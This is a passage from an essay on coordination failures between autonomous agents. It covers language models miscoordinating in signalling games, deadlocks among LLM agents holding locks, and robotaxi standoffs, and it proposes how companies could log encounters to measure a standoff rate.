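Hammond and colleagues may be right that better communication and reasoning will ease miscoordination, but Hayler and colleagues' results suggest that the improvement won't be automatic. In one of their games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal with a light to Bob, who has to guess the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can also guarantee 5 points by removing a wall so that Bob sees the animal, and she should do this if they are strangers with no agreed code.

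Gemini 3 Pro decided that "light on" naturally meant cat, while GPT-5.2 decided that it meant dog. Cars from two makers could likewise disagree about what it means when another car edges forward. The small model Qwen3-14B removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to signal. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, although more reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast often failed in seven of nine such tasks, even when playing with copies of themselves.

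Greater skill can also help agents notice a problem without enabling them to solve it. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of ten agents had to reach a target through their combined guesses. Most groups running a small Llama model guessed too high, overcorrected, guessed too low and repeated the cycle. Reasoning traces from the experiment often included the word "oscillating", so noticing the pattern was not enough to end it.

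Three objections to the fourth premise don't depend on skill. The first is that the harm is small. That is mostly true of the cases so far, which wasted people's time, though a stopped Waymo also delayed an ambulance. Street standoffs don't support the stronger claim by Hammond and colleagues that capable, aligned agents with very similar goals could still produce disastrous results. Stopping is usually the safest thing a car can do, so cautious cars tend to fail by stopping. We can learn little from these cases about agents for which stopping is itself dangerous.

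The second objection, that people can clear a blockage, holds only if there are enough people. During the power cut in San Francisco, a queue for help formed quickly. The same limit applies to software agents. If one person supervises 100 agents and needs five minutes to clear each blockage, that person can handle 12 an hour, so each agent can get stuck no more than about once every eight hours. If the agents worked ten times as fast and blocked each other ten times as often, they would need ten supervisors.

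The third objection is that central planning largely prevents these problems in warehouses. Hammond and colleagues themselves say that such tightly controlled settings avoid the most severe risks. But nobody has that control over agents that belong to different companies, so the warehouse example supports building a shared controller only where their owners will accept one.

The problem may already be growing outside robotics. Database programs avoid interfering with each other by locking a record while they use it, usually for milliseconds. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that a language-model agent may think for several minutes while it holds a lock, so under ordinary locking, deadlocks become "routine rather than exceptional". The traditional cure, cancelling one agent's work and starting again, wastes minutes of expensive computing. *Position* (2026), a paper on the same problem, adds that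 current tests report only how often a team of agents succeeds, so they can't show whether a team failed because it lacked ability or because its members interfered with each other.

A modest form of the fourth premise is therefore plausible. Agents that act at the same time on shared resources, without a common rule or a way to tell themselves apart, will sometimes block each other, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee a way out. The tests also show that the remedy can be simple, since one paragraph in a prompt was enough for Gemini. Getting the same paragraph into agents that different companies built is harder.

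### A record made of videos

Almost everything known about standoffs in the street comes from people who happened to film one, and long and absurd scenes are the most likely to spread. Suppose a city has 1,000 standoffs that last 30 seconds and ten that last ten minutes. If people post videos of one in 1,000 of the short standoffs and one in five of the long ones, there will be one video of a short standoff and two of long ones. Long standoffs would then make up two-thirds of the videos but only about 1% of all standoffs.

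The same filter probably exaggerates how often robotaxis block one another, compared with how often they block other traffic. People are more likely to share a video of two empty cars stuck nose to nose than one of a car stuck behind a van. They rarely film encounters in which one Waymo waits and the other drives past, and human drivers who argue for a minute over a narrow street rarely make the news. Without counts of both kinds of event, a dozen videos can't show whether robotaxis handle such encounters much worse than people do or slightly better.

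Videos also tend to start too late to show how the cars got stuck. The companies have that information in their logs but rarely publish it. The best account of any encounter between driverless vehicles from different makers is still the joint investigation of the MIT–Cornell collision.

### Why the crash record doesn't settle it

Much better figures exist for crashes. Waymo reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. Over that distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, regardless of fault. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. According to Quartz (2026), the research behind an earlier version of these figures was peer-reviewed, and the company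 reports its crashes to federal authorities. Analysts note that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

This safety record is impressive, and standoffs don't contradict it, but they also barely affect it. Two Waymos that face each other for ten minutes without touching add no crashes and no miles, so the crash rate doesn't change. A fleet could block streets for half of every day and still report the same number of crashes per mile. Waymo publishes a measure of safety but no regular measure of liveness, as the first section defines those terms.

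Waymo's cars may avoid some crashes by stopping when a person would have gone. If so, part of their safety record depends on delaying other road users. The added safety could well be worth the delays, but nobody outside the company can measure the tradeoff while crash data are public and delay data are not.

### What would give a rate

A useful standoff rate compares the number of standoffs with the number of times one could have happened. The better way to measure those opportunities is to count encounters in which two driverless cars planned to use the same piece of road at about the same time. Driving software has to predict these conflicts anyway, so a company could log them automatically. Miles and trips are poor measures because most of them involve no other robotaxi.

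For each encounter that ended in a stop of, say, 30 seconds or more, the record should show:

- which vehicle or object each car was waiting for, so that investigators can draw the wait-for graph;
- whether the cars had touched or broken a traffic rule beforehand;
- how the stop ended, whether a car moved by itself, remote staff stepped in or somebody came to fetch it.

Two comparisons would make the rate meaningful. One is the same count for meetings at the same narrow places between a robotaxi and a human driver, and between two human drivers. Roadside cameras could supply these counts. For the other comparison, engineers could rerun the logged scene in a simulator with one car removed. If the remaining car still stopped, the stoppage was not a failure to coordinate.

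Companies could record enough encounters to estimate how often standoffs occur. If 3,000 encounters passed without a standoff, the true rate would very probably be below one in 1,000. To find about ten standoffs at a rate of one in 10,000, a company would need records of 100,000 encounters. If each of Waymo's 4,488 vehicles met another Waymo in a tight spot once a day, the fleet would have about 2,200 such encounters daily and would reach 100,000 in under seven weeks. Recording as many encounters between rival companies' cars would take longer, and each company would have logs from only its own car.
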